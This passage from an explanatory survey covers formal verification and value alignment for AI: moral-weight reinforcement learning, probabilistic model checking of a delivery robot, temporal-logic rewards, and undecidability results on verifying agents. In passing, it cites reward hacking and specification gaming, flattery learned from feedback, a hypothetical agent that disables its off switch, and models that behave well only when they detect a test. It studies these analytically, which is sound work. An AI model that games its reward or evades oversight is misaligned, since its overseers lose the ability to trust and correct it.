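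New agents then trained independently of one another with these weights. All five survived in 100 per cent of runs in the first group and 98 per cent in the second, compared with 10 and 66 per cent for agents trained with a moral weight of zero. This is good evidence that the method can work far beyond what the exact algorithm can handle, but it comes from experiments on two versions of one game. The search also accepts a weight if the group's total moral return is within 4 points of the reference policy's, a tolerance of about 10 per cent of the total for the first group and 14 per cent for the second.

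The results also show why the value rewards matter. In the second group, the agents' total moral return was slightly higher than the reference policy's, but the one inefficient agent's individual return was −18.1 instead of −7.9. The efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for it. The moral reward counts donations and improper withdrawals from the box, but does not measure how the recipient fares.

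### Who chooses the value system

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) separates the ethical problem of deciding which moral theory to encode from the technical problem of encoding it, and focuses on the second. The researchers do not want to infer values only from what people do, because that may teach an agent human habits instead of ethics. The 2023 method takes as input a value system that a society is supposed to share.

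Even choosing to rank the values is a substantive decision. The delivery robot's owners count a close pass as three parcels in their true reward, which makes Steady the best policy. But if they tell the engineer only that safety matters more than parcels, the method counts a close pass as more than six parcels and selects Creep, which is provably optimal under those weights but is not the policy the owners wanted.

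Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, object to fixing the weights before learning, because people's values differ and change. They propose that the agent switch between policies it has already learned, depending on how users react. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, likewise want agents that can adapt to changing values. They credit the 2023 method with following norms, but not with adapting to users or society.

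If a society reorders its values, the designer can reuse the convex hull and repeat only the two quick steps, though the agent must then train again on the new reward. Adding a value requires a new hull. Switching policies after deployment is faster, but Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent corrects itself only after it has done something the user dislikes. Policy switching also suits preferences better than norms. For example, a user in a hurry may be pleased when a robot throws garbage at a stranger, but the stranger's reaction should count too.

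*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) is closer to the critics' position. It describes how to compute Pareto-optimal protocols for an organisation such as a fire department, from which its decision-makers choose one. Rodriguez-Soto et al. explain that it is difficult to define a function that perfectly represents people's preferences between values. Decision-makers can compare finished protocols without one, but firefighters and the people they rescue may still prefer different protocols. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this as a question of governance and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

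## Model checking a system against several objectives

A sufficient ethical weight guarantees ethical behaviour only if the agent learns an optimal policy. Probabilistic model checking can examine any policy, optimal or not. An engineer writes a model of the system and a list of properties, each with a required probability, and a program calculates whether the model can meet them all.

### Asking for several probabilities at once

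Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how to check several properties together. Their model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, which carry labels instead of rewards. The engineer states the properties in a language such as linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In one of their examples, a server has two clients, and every request from each client should eventually get a response. Serving one client may keep the other waiting. Given properties $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$ and probabilities $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the query is whether there is a policy $\sigma$ with

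$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\varphi_i) \ge r_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A positive answer means that some policy meets the requirements, but a particular robot may not follow that policy. To check a trained robot, the engineer puts its policy into the model, leaving only random events undetermined, and the program calculates the resulting probabilities. The engineer can also check whether every possible policy meets the requirements. This is the right check when the choices are outside the engineer's control, such as the order in which a network delivers messages.

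### Two routes and two limits

Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one, and each trip ends in one of three ways:

| Route | Delivers | Collides | Turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The owners want the robot to deliver with probability at least 0.90 and collide with probability at most 0.03. The fast route collides too often and the slow route delivers too rarely. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the two requirements are

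$$0.80 + 0.15p \ge 0.90, \qquad 0.01 + 0.03p \le 0.03.$$

The first requires $p$ to be at least two thirds and the second requires it to be at most two thirds, so the robot must choose the fast route at random with probability exactly two thirds.

Most models involve many decisions in sequence, and for these Etessami and colleagues turn the query into a linear programme. Its unknowns are expected visits, where $y_{s,a}$ is the average number of times in a run that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. In every state where the run can continue, the visits must balance:

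$$\sum_a y_{s,a} = \alpha(s) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, y_{s',a'},$$

where $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The left side counts departures, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. A run enters an end state at most once, so the expected number of arrivals there equals the probability of ending there, and each requirement becomes a linear inequality. A solution also gives a policy: in state $s$, take each action in proportion to its expected visits. If there is no solution, no policy meets the requirements, even one that remembers the whole past.

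With one decision per trip, the balance is simply $y_F + y_S = 1$, and the solution is two thirds and one third. But suppose a robot that turns back may set out again. The balance at the depot is then

$$y_F + y_S = 1 + 0.01\,y_F + 0.19\,y_S.$$

A robot that always takes the slow route now sets out 1/0.81 times on average, or about 1.23. It delivers with probability 0.988 and collides with probability 0.012, well within both limits. An engineer who left second attempts out of the model would have sent the robot down the fast route unnecessarily.

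Some properties, such as visiting each of two places infinitely often, can require a policy with memory. Etessami and colleagues reduce these to questions about reaching end states in a larger model, whose states also record progress toward satisfying each property.

### Finding the trade-offs with weighted sums

The owners may prefer to see all the possible trade-offs before setting limits. For the two routes, the Pareto front is the straight line between the two policies, which includes every random mixture of them. Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners on the front can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so no algorithm can always list them quickly.

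They therefore compute an approximate front, a list that contains, for every achievable combination of probabilities, one that falls short by at most a factor of $1+\epsilon$. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\epsilon$. Even a small $\epsilon$ can allow a much higher failure rate. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the nearest listed substitute for a policy that avoids collisions with probability 0.97 may avoid them with probability 0.9604, which raises the collision rate by almost a third, from 0.03 to 0.0396.

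*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaces the large linear programme with a series of weighted sums. Its algorithm picks weights, finds the best policy for that weighted sum, and records the policy's score on each objective. If some mixture of the recorded policies meets the requirements, the algorithm stops with a positive answer. Otherwise it picks new weights that favour the required combination of scores over everything found so far.

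For the delivery robot, putting all the weight on deliveries selects the fast route, and putting it all on avoiding collisions selects the slow one. Taking the fast route two thirds of the time and the slow route one third of the time meets the limits exactly. If the owners ask for a delivery probability of 0.91, weights of 1 for delivering and 5 for not colliding prove that this is impossible. The fast route scores 0.95 + 5 × 0.96 = 5.75, and the slow route scores 0.80 + 5 × 0.99 = 5.75. Every mixture of the two also scores 5.75, but the owners' request would need 0.91 + 5 × 0.97 = 5.76.

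Weighted sums work here because the checker can combine their solutions. No choice of weights made the landlord's coin the single best policy, but a checker can find Ground and Top with different weights and then choose between them at random. Forejt and colleagues have the system choose once, at the start of a run, so the definition of a run matters. If a run is one trip, each trip has a collision probability of 0.03, but if it is the robot's whole working life, two robots in three will take the fast route every time.

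### The cost of a larger model

On a model with 61,017 states, an older program based on linear programming took 144 seconds to find the best value of one objective under a limit on another, while the new method took less than one second. The older program ran out of memory on the next model in that series, which had 181,129 states. On the largest model that Forejt and colleagues tested, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states, the new method took 66 minutes to answer such a query and 89 minutes to compute the approximate front.

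The time needed to check a model grows moderately with the number of states, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of things in the model. In one test case, a protocol that helps processes reach agreement, the model has 691 states with two processes and 17,455 with three. If the delivery robot and each of three visitors can be in any of 1,000 places, the model has a trillion states before it includes parcels or battery charge.

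Engineers can sometimes avoid building the whole model by checking its parts separately. Suppose they prove that a camera detects people with probability at least 0.99, and that a robot with any such camera stops in time with probability at least 0.98. The combined system then stops in time with probability at least 0.98. To prove the result about the robot, they must show that no behaviour gives detection a probability of at least 0.99 and stopping in time a probability below 0.98, which is a query with two objectives.

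The faster method's results are also less certain. It estimates values by repeated updates and stops when an update changes them by less than a threshold (one millionth in the experiments), even though further small changes could add up to a large one. If a system has a one in ten million chance of reaching a dangerous state at each step and otherwise stays where it is, it will eventually reach the dangerous state, so the correct probability is 1. But the first update raises the estimate only from 0 to one ten-millionth, and the program could stop there. Later methods avoid this error by calculating a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when the two are close.

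### A valid proof and a broken limit

Suppose the fast route's real collision rate is 0.05 instead of 0.04, perhaps because somebody has moved a coffee machine into the corridor. The robot still takes the fast route two times in three, so it now collides with probability

$$\tfrac23 \times 0.05 + \tfrac13 \times 0.01 \approx 0.037.$$

The policy was calculated correctly and the theorem about the model is still true, but the policy breaks the owners' limit. With the correct number, the checker would have reported that no policy meets both requirements. To keep the collision probability at or below 0.03, the robot could take the fast route only half the time, and it would then deliver with probability 0.875.

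A cautious engineer could enter a collision rate of 0.06 for the fast route to allow for errors. The robot could then take that route at most two times in five, so its actual collision probability would be 0.026 and its delivery probability 0.86. A deliberately pessimistic model can thus give a guarantee that holds despite some errors, though the robot makes fewer deliveries. It would not help if the engineer had left out a kind of accident altogether, such as the robot blocking a fire exit.

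### Rewards written in temporal logic

Engineers can also use a temporal formula to train the agent. The usual method turns the formula into a reward machine, a small automaton that reads the labels of the states the agent visits. For "avoid people until the parcel has arrived", it needs three states: on the way, delivered and failed. The reward is 1 in the delivered state and 0 in the other two. Training and checking can then use the same model, with the automaton's state added to the robot's.

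Such a reward gives no information until the robot succeeds. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes how to generate one that also measures partial success. Every label has a value from 0 to 1, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest so far. Suppose a robot must always keep clear of people and eventually deliver. Its clearance over three steps is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and its delivery score is 0, 0 and 1. The formula's value is 0 at the first two steps, because the robot hasn't delivered yet, and 0.7 at the third, because that is its lowest clearance so far.

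At every step, the generated reward provably equals the value of the formula on the run so far, which rules out programming errors that could make the two differ. In experiments, agents trained with these rewards did at least as well as agents trained with all-or-nothing rewards, and in some environments they did better and learned faster.

The theorem concerns each step's reward, but the agent maximises the total. Suppose that leaving a parcel at reception scores 0.6 for delivery, handing it to the recipient scores 1, and the robot can't do both. The robot earns the score at every step from delivery onward. In a run of ten steps, a robot that leaves the parcel at reception in the first step earns 10 × 0.6 = 6, while one that reaches the recipient in the sixth step earns 5 × 1 = 5. Without discounting, training favours reception, even though each step's reward is correct and only the second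 robot fully satisfies "eventually deliver".

The labels can also be wrong, because someone has to write the function that decides when a parcel counts as delivered. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) criticize most work for treating this function as an error-prone black box. They put the conditions into the formula itself. For example, a warehouse robot has picked up the right box if it is within a distance $r$ of a given point, the box's number is H123 and the box's weight is below 10. A standard solver can evaluate these conditions, and a colleague can read them. The position and weight still come from sensors, which may be wrong.

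*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents a program that makes a formula more precise when it is too vague for an agent to learn from. In one example, an agent must cross nine rooms by way of a middle region that contains a trap. The program finds where runs fail and redefines the region to exclude the trap. Ambadkar et al. prove that any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. The old requirements therefore still hold, but the engineer gains no protection against what the old formula left out.

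*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that a robot can satisfy without doing anything useful. The robot must keep returning to its charging station, and without another objective, the best policy is to stay there permanently. A model checker would confirm that this policy satisfies the formula. Using one formula for both training and checking keeps the two consistent, but the check then cannot reveal a mistake in the formula, much as the A/B test of ChatGPT's thumbs-up reward could not reveal flattery.

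### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network adds little difficulty in a finite model, because the checker can run the network once in each state, record its output and treat the result as a table. This stops working when the input is continuous or has a very large number of possible values. A small greyscale camera image with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible values, so the checker has to analyse whole sets of inputs at once.

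For simple networks, a checker can split the problem into cases according to which units are active. A common type of unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise, so the network is a linear function for any given set of active units. Fifty such units could have up to $2^{50}$ patterns of activity, about a quadrillion, though a good checker rules out most of them early. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools handle only networks of this kind with a small or moderate number of layers, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. Methods for checking those are at an early stage.

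Another approach is to find a certificate, a function that proves the robot stays safe without the need to check every path. One kind, called a barrier function, is negative wherever the robot may start and positive wherever it is unsafe. If no move can take the function's value from negative to positive, the robot never becomes unsafe. Researchers often train a second neural network as the barrier function. Training checks the conditions only at sampled points, so they then need a solver to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. If the solver finds a violation, they train the network again. Certificates scale well, but they mostly prove that a system stays within some region or settles into a stable state, and temporal logic can express more properties than these.

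When engineers can't prove that a system meets its specification, they can search for a run that violates it, or monitor the robot in use and stop it when something goes wrong. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the system meets the specification. Monitoring can protect against errors that are noticeable in time, but a slightly wrong probability takes long to detect. For example, after about 1,040 trips on the fast route, a standard test at the 5 per cent level has only an even chance of distinguishing a true collision rate of 0.05 from an assumed rate of 0.04. By then the robot will have had about 52 collisions on that route.

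### Proofs that Claude wrote

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to repair the code before it could complete the proof. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

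Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small, verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so no person has to read it. The model can then try again, and its mistakes waste only computing time. An agent can satisfy a reward model, by contrast, with an answer that merely looks good. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever crash, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program won't.

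The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs enormous numbers of unusual inputs. Each test needs an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 of these programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzz test covers only the inputs that have been tried.

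The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover library code that the entry points never call, or a version compiled for the non-RISC-V processors in most laptops. The gap between model and world is much narrower here than for the delivery robot, because engineers design processors to follow a written specification and the visitors in a corridor don't follow one.

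"Does not crash" is also an unusually easy specification to agree on. It applies to almost any program and requires little of it. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Proving that a library decodes images correctly, or that a robot is considerate, requires someone to define what that means. Making the proof easier to produce does not improve the definition.

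Mathematics offers an even clearer example of an undisputed specification. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines, but the statement of the theorem fits on one line, so a reader can check in a few seconds that it is what was intended.

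Some software tasks come close to this. Theorem argues in *lf-lean* that for certain classes of task, such as translating programs from one language to another, people can write one specification generator and use it for any number of programs. The requirement for a translation is always that the new version should behave like the old one. Human effort then stays constant while the amount of verified code grows. However, an error in the generator would affect every program, and the translation would preserve any fault in the original.

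If proofs no longer required months of expert work, they might still help people find mistakes in specifications by letting them ask more questions. Before training a robot, an engineer could check whether any policy satisfies every requirement without the robot leaving its charging station. If the checker finds such a policy, the specification is missing something. This works only for failures that somebody thinks to check for.

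### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and co-authors, applies the same approach to advanced AI, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its strongest argument is that a proof would cover situations that no tester has tried but that a capable AI system, or a person misusing one, may find. People also don't need to understand or trust the AI that produces a plan, as long as a trusted program can check the plan's proof. Relying on a proof would also avoid being misled by a model that behaves well because it has detected a test.

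Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which NASA landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars have spent heavily and use formal methods for some components, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

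Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are harder to model than a car. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain is 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't clear whose mind to model, since a chatbot's reply may reach anyone. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology, describing the necessary models as far beyond current science.

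A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man. Nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably won't make certain known pathogens. Other proposals are for computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. These properties concern a machine's own behaviour, which engineers can specify much more precisely than "harm". Dickson also says the programme's proponents hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero, but quotes their proposal for DNA synthesis, which is to keep risk below "a conservatively specified bound". Such a bound can allow for ignorance, as the pessimistic collision rate did for the robot.

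The narrower proposals overcome the objection by giving up part of the original aim. A synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous virus that is not on it, and a capable AI could design one. A wider ban would stop more of these viruses but also block more legitimate research. The conservative bound is also hard to set. An engineer can choose a pessimistic collision rate after watching a few thousand trips, but no such record exists for the effects of an AI system more capable than any before it, so nobody knows how pessimistic the model has to be.

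Dickson also predicted in 2024 that AI was unlikely to transform these methods until it was too late. That prediction now looks wrong for proofs about software. Two-year-old estimates of the effort verification takes are no longer reliable, and secure software would remove some of the ways an AI system could escape or do damage. But Dickson's main objection was about models of the physical world, and neither the 123 libraries nor Fermat's Last Theorem required one. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for the verifier, one of the programme's three components, but there is no comparable result yet for the world model or the specification.

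The talk also raises a commercial objection. Its speaker welcomes verified software written by AI, but doubts that developers would accept it in place of generally capable AI, because a system restricted to tasks with a formal specification could not compete. Making proofs easier to produce reduces that disadvantage for programming. It helps less for an assistant that answers medical questions or negotiates a contract, where customers want help because they can't write down in advance what a good result would be.

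## What no general verifier can decide

A model checker can always reach an answer because its model has finitely many states, but Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every possible AI agent. The proof is in his paper that ranks five objectives to keep an agent correctable. An attacker might overwrite those objectives, so he asks what a verifier could establish about an agent of unknown design.

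### An agent that waits for a program to stop

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, a second program could apply it to its own code and do the opposite of the prediction, looping if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

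Nayebi's proof turns the question of whether a program stops into one about safety. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it step by step and commits a forbidden act, such as disabling its off switch, if and only if the program stops. A verifier that could decide, for every agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the forbidden act ever occurs would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

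For instance, the program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that this agent never misbehaves means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists. If one does exist, anyone who runs the agent for long enough will see the forbidden act. Otherwise the run never ends, and no amount of watching can establish that the agent is safe.

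Nayebi also considers verifiers that can consult an oversight protocol, such as a debate between two AI systems. These verifiers still can't decide the question for agents that can consult the same protocol. This result doesn't apply to a verifier with strictly better resources than the agents, but to check all ordinary programs, that verifier would need to do something no ordinary computer can.

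### From one forbidden act to any behaviour

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 to show that a milder definition of misbehaviour would not be easier to check. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs.

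The proof resembles Nayebi's. Suppose a program that never produces any output counts as safe, and let G be some unsafe program. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then behaves like G. If P stops, the new program behaves like G and is unsafe; otherwise, it produces no output and is safe. A safety verifier would again reveal whether P stops. If producing no output counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of G.

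Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behavior, such as "never insults the user" or "always translates correctly". It does not apply to properties of the code itself, so a verifier can still check that a program has fewer than 1,000 lines or contains no instruction for opening a network connection.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. If an update rule can turn some safe system into an unsafe one, no program can decide for every system whether the next update will preserve its safety. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose a system can install a new version only after a small program has checked a proof that the version never opens a network connection. The system can keep changing indefinitely without ever going online. The extended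 theorem doesn't cover this case, because such an update rule never turns a safe system into an unsafe one.

### Building agents that a verifier can check

Both results concern all programs and unlimited time. For any particular agent, the question has an answer that somebody may be able to prove, as Claude did for properties of 123 software libraries. Real computers also have limited memory. A machine with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^n$ states, so if it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, watching it for that long would show whether it halts. But 300 bits already allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so for physical machines this check would take too long.

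The strongest reply to the impossibility results is that developers can choose which agents to build, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, a 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues proposes restricting AI to finite machines that always halt, so that a verifier can in principle check every case.

Requiring agents to halt would not be enough to make their behavior decidable. An agent could take a number $n$ as input, run some fixed program for $n$ steps, and misbehave if the program has stopped by then. This agent always halts, but deciding whether any input makes it misbehave requires deciding whether the program ever halts, which is Turing's halting problem. The designer also has to limit the inputs or the number of steps. An agent that must finish within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

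Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system doesn't help if the system can turn into another. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary property holds in every finite system, whatever its size. However, a developer can cap the memory available to an agent and its successors, which makes the number of possible successors finite, though enormous. This objection is therefore also about how long checking would take.

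Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier for highly expressive systems can be at once sound (it approves only safe systems), complete (it approves all safe systems) and fast. Developers can save time by giving up completeness, so that the verifier approves only what it can prove safe. Compilers already reject some harmless programs because their rules can't prove those programs harmless, and programmers then rewrite the code.

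Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests using neural networks to write programs together with their proofs, instead of deploying the networks directly. At the time, the method succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Requiring a valid proof before anything runs would also block an agent that an attacker had altered. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents to a class that a verifier can decide, and looks for guarantees that apply to any agent over a limited time.

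### What a clean sample can prove

Nayebi states in Proposition 5 that safety over a limited number of steps can be checked efficiently. An agent is safe in this sense if the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The check is efficient in that a randomized program gives the right answer with high probability for every agent, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the agent's and environment's description. He calls short horizons a "decidable island" and gives evaluations of thousands of tokens as an example.

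The proof relies on sampling, which can't establish that a probability is zero. Like the delivery robot's collision-free trips, 3,000 runs without a violation only give an upper bound on the violation rate. That bound is about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, so the true rate could be one in a million rather than zero.

An agent that guesses the answer to a logic puzzle shows how serious the gap is. The puzzle has 100 switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off". The agent sets each switch by tossing a coin, checks the conditions, and misbehaves only if all of them hold. All this takes a fraction of a second, so the horizon is short. If exactly one setting solves the puzzle, the probability of misbehaviour is

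$$\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx \frac{1}{1.27 \times 10^{30}}.$$

Three thousand runs would almost certainly all be clean. They would also be clean if the puzzle had no solution, in which case the agent would be safe. To tell the safe agent from the unsafe one, a verifier has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for all such puzzles would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, which includes many problems in timetabling and circuit design. If Proposition 5 were correct, it would provide a fast randomised method for all of these problems.

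The proof contains no such method. The verifier runs the agent a number of times, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the average is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in a fifth of its runs would therefore usually pass. Nayebi chooses enough runs to bring the average within one half of the true probability. This is too loose for the threshold, because an agent that misbehaves in 70% of its runs could then average 0.2 and pass. With more runs, the test could reliably separate agents that never misbehave from agents that do so at least half the time, but this result is much weaker than the proposition.

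A designer can replace the requirement of exactly zero violations with a small tolerance, such as one violation in a million runs, and test it by sampling. About three million runs without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the tolerance is met, and a tolerance of one in a billion needs about three billion. That many runs is practical for a fast program in a simulator, but not for an agent whose every run takes a day.

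Nayebi adds that the check can be a zero-knowledge proof, so that a company need not disclose its model's weights to the verifier. But in the protocol he describes, the company sends no messages and the verifier runs the test itself. The verifier's input is a full description of the agent, so it already has the weights.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, the same class as showing that a puzzle has no solution. This agrees with the example of the puzzle agent and contradicts Proposition 5 unless fast methods exist for all these problems. Yao also calls safe AI through machine learning "logically impossible", but this doesn't follow, because the hardness result concerns the worst cases, and existing solvers handle many industrial puzzles with millions of variables. Yao further argues that safe policies have zero volume in the space of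 all policies. Programs that sort a list correctly are also a vanishing share of all programs, but programmers write them easily because they don't pick programs at random.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A verifier needs a specification, and the people and AI systems involved may need to exchange a lot of information before they agree about it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much. The framework has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ tasks, each with one objective. An objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and there are up to $D$ states for each task. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

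$$\Pr\bigl(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\,\bigr) > 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent $i$ expects given its information. Agreement means that any two agents' expected scores are very likely to be close.

For example, suppose the delivery robot and its owner both estimate a safety score for the day's route. The owner estimates 0.9, but the robot estimates 0.6 because it has detected a group of visitors arriving. If they have to agree within 0.05, they keep exchanging estimates until they do.

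The main theorem, numbered 2.1 in the first version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), and 1 in the later one, gives a number of messages that is always enough for fully rational agents with unlimited computing power:

$$T = O\!\left(M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right).$$

The first term counts the messages the agents need to reach a shared starting belief, and the second counts those in the discussion that follows. The second term contains $M^3$ because the agents must agree on all $M$ objectives at once. To keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$, Nayebi allows each objective a chance of only $\delta/M$. The number of messages needed for one objective grows with the inverse square of its allowed chance of failure, so it rises by a factor of $M^2$, and summing over the $M$ objectives adds another factor of $M$.

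For some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs at least on the order of $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The table gives the factor by which each expression grows when one quantity doubles.

| Quantity doubled | First term of upper bound | Second term of upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives ($M$) | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Agents ($N$) | 4 | 128 | 4 |
| States per task ($D$) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

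Doubling the number of objectives can thus multiply the number of messages guaranteed to suffice by almost eight. This increase is specific to one protocol and its analysis, and a better protocol might avoid it. The lower bound shows only that the number of messages needed in the worst case at least doubles.

Linear growth is not very alarming. With two agents, 10,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound is about 266,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. Nayebi's warning that encoding all human values is intractable therefore holds only if there are an enormous number of objectives, such as one for each state of the world. Developers also train language models on trillions of words about what people want before labeling any replies, so people may not need to supply most of the bits again.

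The number of states, $D$, is a bigger problem than the number of objectives. A world with 100 yes-or-no features has about $10^{30}$ states, and each further feature doubles the number. For one class of protocols, in which no single bit changes the odds too much and the agents first establish a shared starting belief, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to $D$. Reducing the number of objectives from 100 to five makes this bound 20 times smaller, but adding five features makes it 32 times larger. Fewer objectives help much more if each depends on only a few features. Keeping an off switch working may be such an objective, but low impact may not be, because it depends on how much of the world the designer wants to protect.

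### Whether agreement helps to write a reward

The framework takes the objectives as given. If the robot's safety score ignores glass doors, the robot and its owner can still agree on it perfectly. They can also both expect 0.9 when the right figure is 0.2, because the definition compares their expectations only with each other. The theorem therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to find a missing objective or a wrong weight.

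Nayebi's framework comes closer to reward design if the unknown state includes what a person wants. Nayebi relates it to training from human feedback, with helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy as the objectives and people's ratings as the messages. The robot might not know how much its owner minds noise, and the owner's answers would bring the robot's and owner's expected scores closer together, but someone must still decide to ask about noise. The lower bound then sets a minimum on how much people must communicate to convey their preferences in the worst case, much as Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain.

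Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because any finite sample misses some rare states where the loss is high. The supporting theorem shows that, for one kind of sampling protocol and some starting beliefs, the number of samples can grow exponentially with $D$. This supports the claim that the agents will leave some states unexamined, but it doesn't show that an agent will find and exploit those states, because nobody in the framework chooses actions to maximise a reward. For example, a robot's reward for driving on the roof might be badly wrong, but the robot can't exploit the error if it can't reach the roof. Nayebi's practical advice that developers concentrate their tests on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous holds up better than the claim of inevitability.

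### Fewer objectives or stronger institutions

Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, and offers the five ranked ones as an example. A short list is easier to agree on but omits more, which is a problem because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem an optimiser depletes whatever its proxy omits. To address this, Nayebi fills most of the list with objectives about human control, so that people can step in when the agent harms something the list leaves out.

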